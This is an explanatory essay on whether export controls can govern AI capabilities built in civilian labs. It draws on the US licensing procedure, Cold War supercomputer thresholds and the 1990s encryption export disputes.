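# Can export controls govern capabilities that originate in civilian AI labs?

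## What an export control does, and why company-made technology tests it

An export control is a legal duty to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad or to a foreign person. Governments use export controls mainly to keep rivals from acquiring technology with military value. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports under its own rules. Most dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Such items include machine tools, computers, chips and encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

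Companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for paying customers, and armed forces adopt it afterwards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how US controls spread from advanced chips in October 2022 to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in January 2025, and to access to running models in June 2026. Whether export controls, which were built around shipments, can govern this technology depends on what they require people to do. The easiest way to see those requirements is to follow one sale.

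### One sale, step by step

Suppose a workshop in Chad orders a $10,000 metalworking machine from a firm in Ohio. The price, the country and the imaginary list entry come from a worked example that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* uses to teach exporters the procedure.

The firm begins with the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes the items it controls. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. This machine's is 2A000. The 2 stands for materials processing, one of ten categories. The A means equipment; other letters mark test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The last three digits show the main reason for control, here national security. In January 2025 BIS wrote an entry for model weights, 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The firm has to classify its own machine, and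 a mistake does not remove its duty to have a licence.

The firm then checks the destination on BIS's Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in a cell means that the exporter needs a licence. BIS controls this machine for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X under national security but not under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000. If the firm cannot use the other exception open to goods under this entry, it has to apply for a licence.

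A machine not on the list would have the catch-all label EAR99, and the firm could skip the chart but would still have to check the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* bases an exporter's duties on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. An unlisted machine can still need a licence if the workshop in Chad makes parts for a missile programme.

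Officials then review the application on the timetable set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*. The Bureau (BIS) has nine days to approve the application, signal a refusal, ask for more information or pass it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application and have 30 days to make a recommendation; a department that doesn't reply is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three committees and up to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting pauses for steps such as a check on the buyer. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give the firm its legal grounds, and the firm has 20 days to respond. A licence covers only the item, use and parties in the application, and a false statement in the application makes the licence void.

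Shipping without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation, according to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, after which no one else may take part in an export with it. In February 2026, BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, had sent about $126 million of machines to Korea for assembly and then on to a company in China. According to BIS, that company had been on the Entity List, a register of organisations that trigger a licence duty, since 2020. The penalty was twice the value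 of the goods, the most the law allows.

### Tools for the harder cases

The Ohio firm can also export without shipping anything. If it shows controlled design information to one of its engineers who is an Indian citizen, it has made a deemed export to India. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and a conversation or a look at the drawings can be a release. US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected individuals are exempt. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

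By statute, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The drafters had things like blueprints in mind. The EAR's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not then refer to anything like a language model.

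The Bureau of Industry and Security no longer counts unclassified technology or software as subject to the EAR once a company makes it available to the public with no limits on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make guns. Fundamental research that scientists intend to publish is also exempt, but it loses the exemption if the company decides to keep the results to itself. On a plain reading, AI model weights are, oddly, subject to the EAR only until the firm that made them posts them for anyone to download.

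BIS also claims authority over some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. So a chip from a foreign factory may need a US licence to be shipped between two other countries. Under a separate test, a foreign product generally comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a handful of the most restricted destinations.

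End-use controls depend on who the customer is and what it will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list, if the exporter knows that it is for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS reviews these licence applications with a presumption of denial. In May 2025, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* applied this approach to AI. A company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre may need a licence if it knows that the centre will train a model for a party headquartered in China and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Sellers may not "self-blind" to avoid finding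 out. But it is hard for a chip seller to know how a general-purpose model will be used before anyone has trained it.

The quickest tool is the is-informed letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once and needs no published rule. Under BIS's rules for end-use controls, even goods already in transit have to stop. The letters are private and often come before public restrictions, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes their growing use, including a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025. In June 2026, Commerce used one to require a licence for foreign access to two models from the AI developer Anthropic.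 According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that this letter had no interagency review and needed none, which sets it apart from the Ohio firm's case. Defense, Energy and State get a formal say when a company applies for a licence, which may be some time after the letter has stopped its exports.

### Weights, compute and know-how

A government that wants to keep an AI capability within its borders can try to restrict compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run a model), the model weights, or the know-how of the people who build models. These three differ greatly in how they can be moved abroad.

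| | Can the holder copy it? | Can officials count it? | Can they see it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No. A chip's owner cannot duplicate it | Chips, yes. Rented hours only through the provider's records | Chips pass through customs. Rented time does not |
| Model weights | Yes, exactly and for almost nothing | No. A copy leaves the original where it was | Hardly. They travel as an ordinary file |
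| Know-how | Yes, but slowly, by teaching, hiring and publishing | No | Only indirectly, when people change jobs or papers appear |

Chips are therefore the closest thing in AI to the machine from Ohio. The weak point is remote access, which means using chips or a model over a network without moving them. Mayer Brown notes that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

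Weights are in some ways the best match for the law, since they are a distinct piece of technology and whoever holds them can run the model, given enough computing power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit, but notes that when customers use a model over the internet, the weights never leave the company's servers, so a control on the weights would not reach ordinary users. It would reach the company's own foreign staff, but it could not retrieve stolen weights, because the thief can make any number of copies.

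Know-how is the hardest of the three to put in a list entry. Woodward and Rogoyski argue, partly from experience with encryption in the 1990s, that controls lose much of their effect over time as experts move to the countries with the best pay and the most powerful AI infrastructure. That seems right as a tendency, but it leaves open how long the loss takes, and a few years may matter a great deal in this field.

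### When the technology starts in a company

In a defence programme, the state pays for the work, can classify the results, and decides who may join before there is anything to export. With GPS, for example, the US government deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. This control was easy to exercise, but it did not prevent substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski say the mere possibility of denial led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

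With frontier AI, the government starts from a much weaker position. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. The companies owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to the law. They sell abroad early and recruit worldwide. By the time officials decide that a model is dangerous, foreign customers may already have built it into their work, and foreign researchers may have helped to make it. The government then has to take away access under a licensing system designed to withhold it in the first place. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the flaw that worried the government.

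Foreign revenue matters too, and the argument about it is much older than AI. William Reinsch, who ran US dual-use controls in the 1990s as under secretary of commerce for export administration, explains it in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS. Controlling too little lets adversaries get military capabilities, but controlling too much cuts off sales that pay for the next generation of products and pushes buyers towards other suppliers, whose goods may be worse but are better than nothing. China is both the best customer of American technology firms and the biggest threat to them. Reinsch has seen the same dilemma with night-vision equipment, communications satellites, fast computers, encryption, chips and the machines that make chips.

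Reinsch thinks both camps in Washington are wrong. The hawks want to keep the best technology at home, but they assume that American products will always be ahead and discount the damage to the firms that make them. The doves want to sell the American version to the whole world so that nobody buys the Chinese one, but they ignore how much of it will reach China and Russia through carelessness or smuggling. Such leaks did less harm when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind. Reinsch sees no clearly better policy. He compares the competition to a marathon, which a runner can win only by going faster or by tripping the other runner, and he thinks going faster has always been the better answer.

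This is sensible advice for a country, but it is less help to an official who has to approve or refuse a licence application. The six examples show that buyers found or built alternatives, but they leave out the value of delay. A control that held a rival back for five years before that happened might have been well worth having.

### What would count as working

The US government long had no good way to settle such arguments. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no systematic way to tell whether export controls were effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. This is difficult partly because "effective" can mean several things. The strictest meaning is denial, where the workshop in Chad never gets the machine or anything like it. A control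 can also succeed by delay, if the workshop gets an equivalent three years later, or by added cost, if it has to pay a smuggler double. A control can also help officials see who has what. Even a licence that BIS grants readily leaves a record of the item, the buyer and the intended use, which may be useful if the machine later turns up somewhere else.

How much of this a control achieves, and whether it is worth the price, turns on five questions:

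- Can officials define the item? A machine tool has a measurable precision. A model's dangerous abilities may depend on who is asking it and how good its safeguards are.
- Can anyone see it move? If not, the control relies on the honesty of exporters and on luck.
- Is there a substitute outside the control? The technical term is foreign availability, the supply of an equivalent item from sources the control does not reach.
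- Do the other countries that make the item join in? If one of them stays out, its firms can take the order.
- What does the control cost the home industry, in sales, in staff and in money for research?

The last of these also affects the substitutes. A workshop that cannot buy a machine from Ohio is ready to buy it from anyone who starts making it elsewhere, and its money helps that competitor improve.

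## 1976–2006: controls on computers and scientific know-how

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls with other countries that could supply the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western goods and technology from adding to the military strength of the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, agreed on lists of items to withhold. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. The United States could therefore refuse to sell a computer to the Soviet Union and also stop a French or Japanese firm from making the sale.

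This worked because the members had a common enemy. After the Soviet Union broke up, they wanted to trade with Russia and its former allies, and they closed CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

CoCom's controls on computers were probably among its more successful. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. The most powerful machine that Soviet factories produced in series, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million calculations per second, while the American Cray-1, released in 1976, could reach 160 million. CoCom's controls don't explain the whole gap, since the Soviet chip industry was weak anyway, but a lag of about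 a decade is consistent with a successful policy of delay.

### Know-how and the universities

By the mid-1970s some officials thought the controls targeted the wrong thing. J. Fred Bucy Jr., an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led a task force that reviewed them for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Bucy report's main conclusion was that control of design and manufacturing know-how was "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority and that everything else was secondary (Defense Science Board, 1976).

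The case for controlling know-how is that a country that learns to make computers can build thousands and improve the design, whereas buying a computer gets it a single machine that will be out of date in a few years. A government can also stop next year's shipments, but it can't make foreign engineers forget what they have learned. Soviet buyers seem to have valued know-how for similar reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they wanted complete industrial processes for making microelectronics, and computer designs and concepts as well as the machines.

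Know-how also travels through lectures, papers and foreign students. The Reagan administration planned to tighten export controls, do more against industrial espionage, and press universities to reduce what Soviet visitors could learn from open research. Officials could already use export law to apply that pressure, because sharing technical information with a foreigner could require a licence. Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, described a clash between scientists' desire to publish freely and the government's need to keep some information from adversaries. The physicist Dale Corson quoted him in *What price security?* and did not dismiss the worry.

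Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had led a National Academy of Sciences panel on the question. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), accepted that the Soviet Union was gaining from American technology but attributed very little of this to open science. The panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with "security by accomplishment" (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) and thought the second might serve the country better. Scientists who share results find mistakes and new ideas sooner, so secrecy can slow the country that imposes it. William Reinsch makes much the same argument when he advises running faster rather than tripping the other runner.

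President Reagan largely sided with the panel. In September 1985 he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government was to classify the work where national security required control. Officials who wanted secrecy therefore had to make a formal decision rather than informally pressure a professor.

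*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed NSDD-189 as the end of a dispute that began with the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and the memorandum sent to the Cabinet with it. The directive does allow restrictions under existing statutes, including export control law. Still, the policy has lasted, and the Defense Department later reaffirmed it in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

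The directive did not settle how to treat companies. Its definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, where most of the know-how that worried Bucy was found. In 1985 a university laboratory was usually easy to tell apart from a chip factory, but the same people at a modern AI company may work on one result that is published and another that is kept secret.

### Putting a number on a supercomputer

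Finished computers looked easier to control than knowledge. Until the mid-1980s an American firm needed a licence to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Then manufacturers around the world began making personal computers by the million, and officials had no practical way to track them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on it had to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

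Japan was the United States' only serious competitor in supercomputers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports of them jointly. At first they kept a list of about ten models. In 1991 they replaced it with a performance threshold, using a measure that CoCom had adopted the year before.

The measure was composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter calculated how many operations each of a machine's processors could carry out per second under ideal conditions, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled, and combined the results into one score. The score depended only on the hardware, not on the customer's software, so it was easy to calculate before a sale. But two machines with the same score could perform very differently on a real problem, because much of the work in a large calculation is moving data between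 memory and processors.

### The Goodman test

Choosing the number was harder than calculating it. Goodman and colleagues argued that a threshold makes sense only if three things are true:

- Some important military task needs a high-performance computer, and can't be done properly without one.
- A country of concern has the scientific and military ability to make use of the result.
- Governments can actually control computers of the kind the task needs.

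These conditions set a floor and a ceiling. The floor, *L*, is the performance of the most powerful computer whose export nobody can control or that countries of concern already have. The ceiling, *U*, is the performance of the least powerful computer that can do the military task. A defensible threshold *T* satisfies *L* ≤ *T* < *U*. Controlling computers below *L* burdens exporters without stopping anyone from getting them, while a threshold at or above *U* allows the export of a computer that can do the task. If *U* is below *L*, no threshold can keep such computers from countries of concern.

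To find the floor, the Stanford team looked at how computers were sold and used. A traditional supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, often needed liquid cooling, and depended on the maker's engineers, who could see what the customer was doing. Silicon Graphics sold its large workstations through dealers. In 1994 a two-processor model cost $128,000 and the 18-processor version $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small one without a licence, switch it off, add more processors and restart it. Manufacturers thought they could track between 200 and several thousand machines, and there were already several thousand of these workstations. The team put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000.

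Military weather forecasting shows how the test works. A global forecast with points 120 kilometres apart ran on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS, so controls could not deny it to anyone. A forecast detailed enough for planning air strikes or landings, with points 45 kilometres apart, needed more than 10,000 MTOPS. The American armed forces used Cray machines rated at 10,625 and considered them barely adequate. In 1995 *L* was about 5,000 and *U* about 10,000, so a threshold of, for example, 7,000 would have kept the detailed forecast out of reach. The study projected that *L* would pass 10,000 in about 1998, after which this task could no longer justify any threshold.

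By then, other tasks no longer justified controls on computers. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, and its senior computing staff thought that a 0.8-MTOPS machine would have been just enough. The F-22 fighter was much harder to design, but the 958-MTOPS Cray used for it was also far below the 1995 floor. Code-breaking by trying every key can easily be divided among many small computers. Designing first-generation nuclear weapons takes no more than a personal computer, and designing later ones requires test data that no computer can supply. The strongest remaining cases for controls were tasks such as designing acoustic sensors for submarine warfare, which needed at least 20,000 MTOPS and could not easily be divided among smaller machines.

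The study found a usable but narrow gap in 1995. One cluster of military applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. Experts at a Pentagon-sponsored meeting in 1997 found that the performance of real machines could differ from their MTOPS score by a factor of two. An error of that size is larger than the gap between a floor of 5,000 and a ceiling of 7,000. The 1998 sequel, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to find applications that clearly met all three conditions. The researchers had also asked the government which countries could use such computers for which purposes, and had received few answers.

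### Raising the threshold

The 1995 study provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced that October. The policy set a short-lived threshold of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. The first cluster of military applications began at that level.

| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Agreement between the United States and Japan |
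| February 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Military buyers needed a licence from 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Followed the 1998 sequel |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Military buyers still had a lower limit |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same limit for civilian and military buyers. Officials expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton's last increase |
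| January 2002 | 190,000 | Officials expected a flood of 32-processor servers |

*From 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and other countries in the same group.*

That is seven increases in eight years, and a rise of nearly a thousandfold. The usual explanation, that ordinary processors caught up, is right for most of the period. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip alone scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the 1994 limit for an entire supercomputer. Commercial customers now paid for most of the progress, and the federal government had become a less important backer of the industry.

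The last increase is harder to defend. The White House had justified it by telling Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor servers in early 2002. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that only one, Unisys, was making them by May. The forecast came from the computer industry, which had asked for the change, and Commerce had done no formal study of foreign availability. Little trade was at stake, since in 2001 Commerce received only 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one.

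Meanwhile the military side of the test had almost disappeared. The law required the President to list the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers and assess the effect on national security. In 2000 the White House mentioned 22 such uses, although the 1998 sequel had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. By 2002 computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Pentagon's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. In the terms of the Goodman test, the government was raising the limit as *L* rose and no longer considering *U*.

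### Clusters and the new measure of 2006

The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps, but said they didn't matter because buyers could link small computers together. India had shown something similar ten years earlier. American officials had let India's weather bureau have a Cray supercomputer in 1986, with safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building their own supercomputer, the Param, from processors sold on the open market. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, France, Germany and Britain.

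A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network. Software divides a problem into pieces, sends one to each machine and combines the answers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence threshold was 28,000. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and much of the software was free.

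Export law had no good way to control clusters of computers. A licence applies to an item that someone ships, but a cluster does not exist until the buyer assembles it, from parts that may all be legal to export. Adding up the MTOPS of the parts doesn't give a meaningful measure of the cluster's performance, because the machines spend time waiting for data from one another. Officials and experts gave GAO a dozen ideas for repairing the system, including counting processors, fitting exported computers with remote monitors and controlling network equipment. Most would not have helped control clusters, and factories all over the world already made the network equipment.

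Clusters were poor substitutes for high-performance computers for some purposes, though. In one test of a weather model, up to 16 linked workstations ran four times slower than a single-processor Cray, and adding machines beyond eight brought little benefit. A Pentagon analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. Experts at Los Alamos said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without the manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. This partly supports the Bucy report, because buyers could get the hardware anywhere but still had to learn how to use it. Learning to use it was not much of a barrier for India or China, which had plenty of skilled people at low wages.

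In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on the long numbers used in scientific work. It multiplies each processor's speed by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for ordinary ones. A traditional vector supercomputer therefore reaches the limit at a third of the raw speed of a machine built from ordinary chips. This fitted what Pentagon officials had told GAO in 2000, that the computers most worth controlling were specialised ones for problems that clusters handle badly. Industry experts estimated the market for them at about 300 machines a year, few enough to track.

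The new measure still could not stop a buyer from assembling a cluster after delivery. Today's chip thresholds partly close that gap by applying to individual processors, and the 10^26-operation threshold in the January 2025 rule on AI models applies to a whole training run, however many machines share the work. But Goodman and colleagues had also noticed that a given task tends to need less computing power as algorithms improve. A fixed threshold can therefore become too high to cover a dangerous use even if hardware does not improve.

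## 1991–2000: the fight over encryption exports

Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, could leave the United States over a telephone line, while a supercomputer had to go through a port. By the early 1990s the software ran on ordinary personal computers, which the Commerce Department had begun to decontrol in 1985. American officials still controlled the software more strictly than the computers, because the law classified most of it as a weapon.

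### A munition on a floppy disk

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learns more when its targets use weak encryption or none. The State Department therefore kept encryption on the Munitions List, which also included tanks and body armour. The encryption entry covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", wording that appears in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996).

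The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the fullest account of how the controls worked. Congress ordered the study, and 13 of the 16 committee members were cleared to see classified evidence. After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent forever. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were building, since a firm that wanted to export had to show officials its product.

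Classifying a product as a munition gave the government more freedom to delay or refuse an export licence. Commerce had 120 days to decide on a dual-use item, and by law it had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere. The State Department, which licensed munitions, had no deadline, could ignore foreign supply, and could refuse a licence on grounds as general as the national interest. It sometimes kept its reasons secret, leaving the applicant unable to find out what was wrong with the product.

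In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to Commerce's lighter rules if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length, and American companies could usually get permission to protect their own foreign offices with encryption. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The 1996 computer threshold, by contrast, was supported by a study of military tasks.

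### The arithmetic of a key

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, has about 72 quadrillion, so searching for it takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long.

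In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key that a Netscape browser had used to encrypt a message. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January an undergraduate at MIT did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key takes about 2,700 years.

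That made DES look safe, but only against an attacker with one such computer. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, the company behind RC2 and RC4, offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths.

| Date | Key | Who found it | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student | About 250 university workstations | 3.5 hours |
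| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Tens of thousands of computers in their idle time | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | distributed.net, another volunteer project | Tens of thousands of computers in their idle time | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group | One purpose-built machine, costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |

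The Foundation's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found the key in 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky, since trying every DES key would have taken about nine days. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

A sensible export limit had to allow keys long enough to stop thieves but short enough for the NSA to break. Once a non-profit group could build a machine that broke DES for the price of a house, few key lengths met both conditions. Users could easily protect themselves by choosing a longer key. The same machine would need more than 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key.

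### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Programmers in several countries helped to write the second version, which used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges.

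If someone in California put an encryption program on a computer there and someone in Norway downloaded it, it was unclear which of them had exported it. The National Research Council's committee looked for an official answer and found none. The closest guidance was a State Department letter of March 1994, which suggested that posting encryption software was acceptable if only computers in the United States and Canada could reach it. The owner could instead keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and publish the current name beside a notice that the software was for Americans and Canadians only.

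The Clinton administration hoped to permit strong encryption while keeping a way to read it. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could collect both halves. Each call carried a block of data identifying the chip, so investigators knew which key to request. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge this block, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A forger needed about 65,536 tries, which took well under an hour. Apart from this flaw, few foreign customers wanted a telephone whose keys the US government held.

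Officials then tried to get the same access through export licences. In 1995 they offered to relax controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held a copy of the key. From late 1996 a company could export 56-bit products without this feature only if it filed a plan to develop products that had it, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The policy, known as key recovery, hurt American sellers, probably unintentionally. In 1998 a panel advising the Commerce Department found that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

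### Books, disks and three lawsuits

The controls were much weaker for printed code than for code on disk. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code of several ciphers. The department told him it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department ruled that the diskette was a munition.

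PGP's supporters used this distinction. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The rules of December 1996 still exempted print, though officials reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version and sent the books to Europe, where more than 70 volunteers scanned thousands of pages, corrected the errors and built a working program.

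Karn sued over his diskette and lost. Judge Charles Richey held in March 1996 that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department puts on the Munitions List. He also held that the restriction did not violate free speech, since it did not depend on the ideas in the code. Camp notes in *Code as Speech* that the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court after the rules changed.

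Daniel Bernstein did better for a while. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. He thought this was absurd, and wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his instructions in English and, at first, his academic paper.

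In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, so requiring a licence before publishing it was a prior restraint on speech. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and no court could review a refusal. The 90-day limit on licence decisions, which still exists, did not satisfy the judges because it stopped applying once officials referred a case to the President.

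The full court withdrew this decision within five months to rehear the case, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. The government relaxed the rules before the court could rehear the case. Bernstein finally lost in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

The ruling that survived is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Commerce officials had told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and the rule would reduce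 it. Because the rules had just changed, the judges returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the government had shown this.

No court issued a final judgment against the encryption controls. The lawsuits may still have helped end the controls sooner, since officials had good reason to avoid a full Ninth Circuit ruling on the old regulations.

### Foreign products and lost sales

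Software companies made the more practical objection that foreigners could get encryption anyway. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, began counting foreign products in 1993 and had found 656 by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues continued the count at George Washington University and published the results in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted requests to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

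Wolfe concluded in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* that the controls were futile, but the counts of foreign products do not quite prove it. Hoffman and colleagues judged the foreign products about as good as American ones on average, but the earlier survey had relied heavily on brochures. When the National Research Council examined that survey, the surveyors had obtained copies of fewer than 10% of the products on their list. The Council's committee read some of the brochures and found a British product that accepted a single-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. However, the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better.

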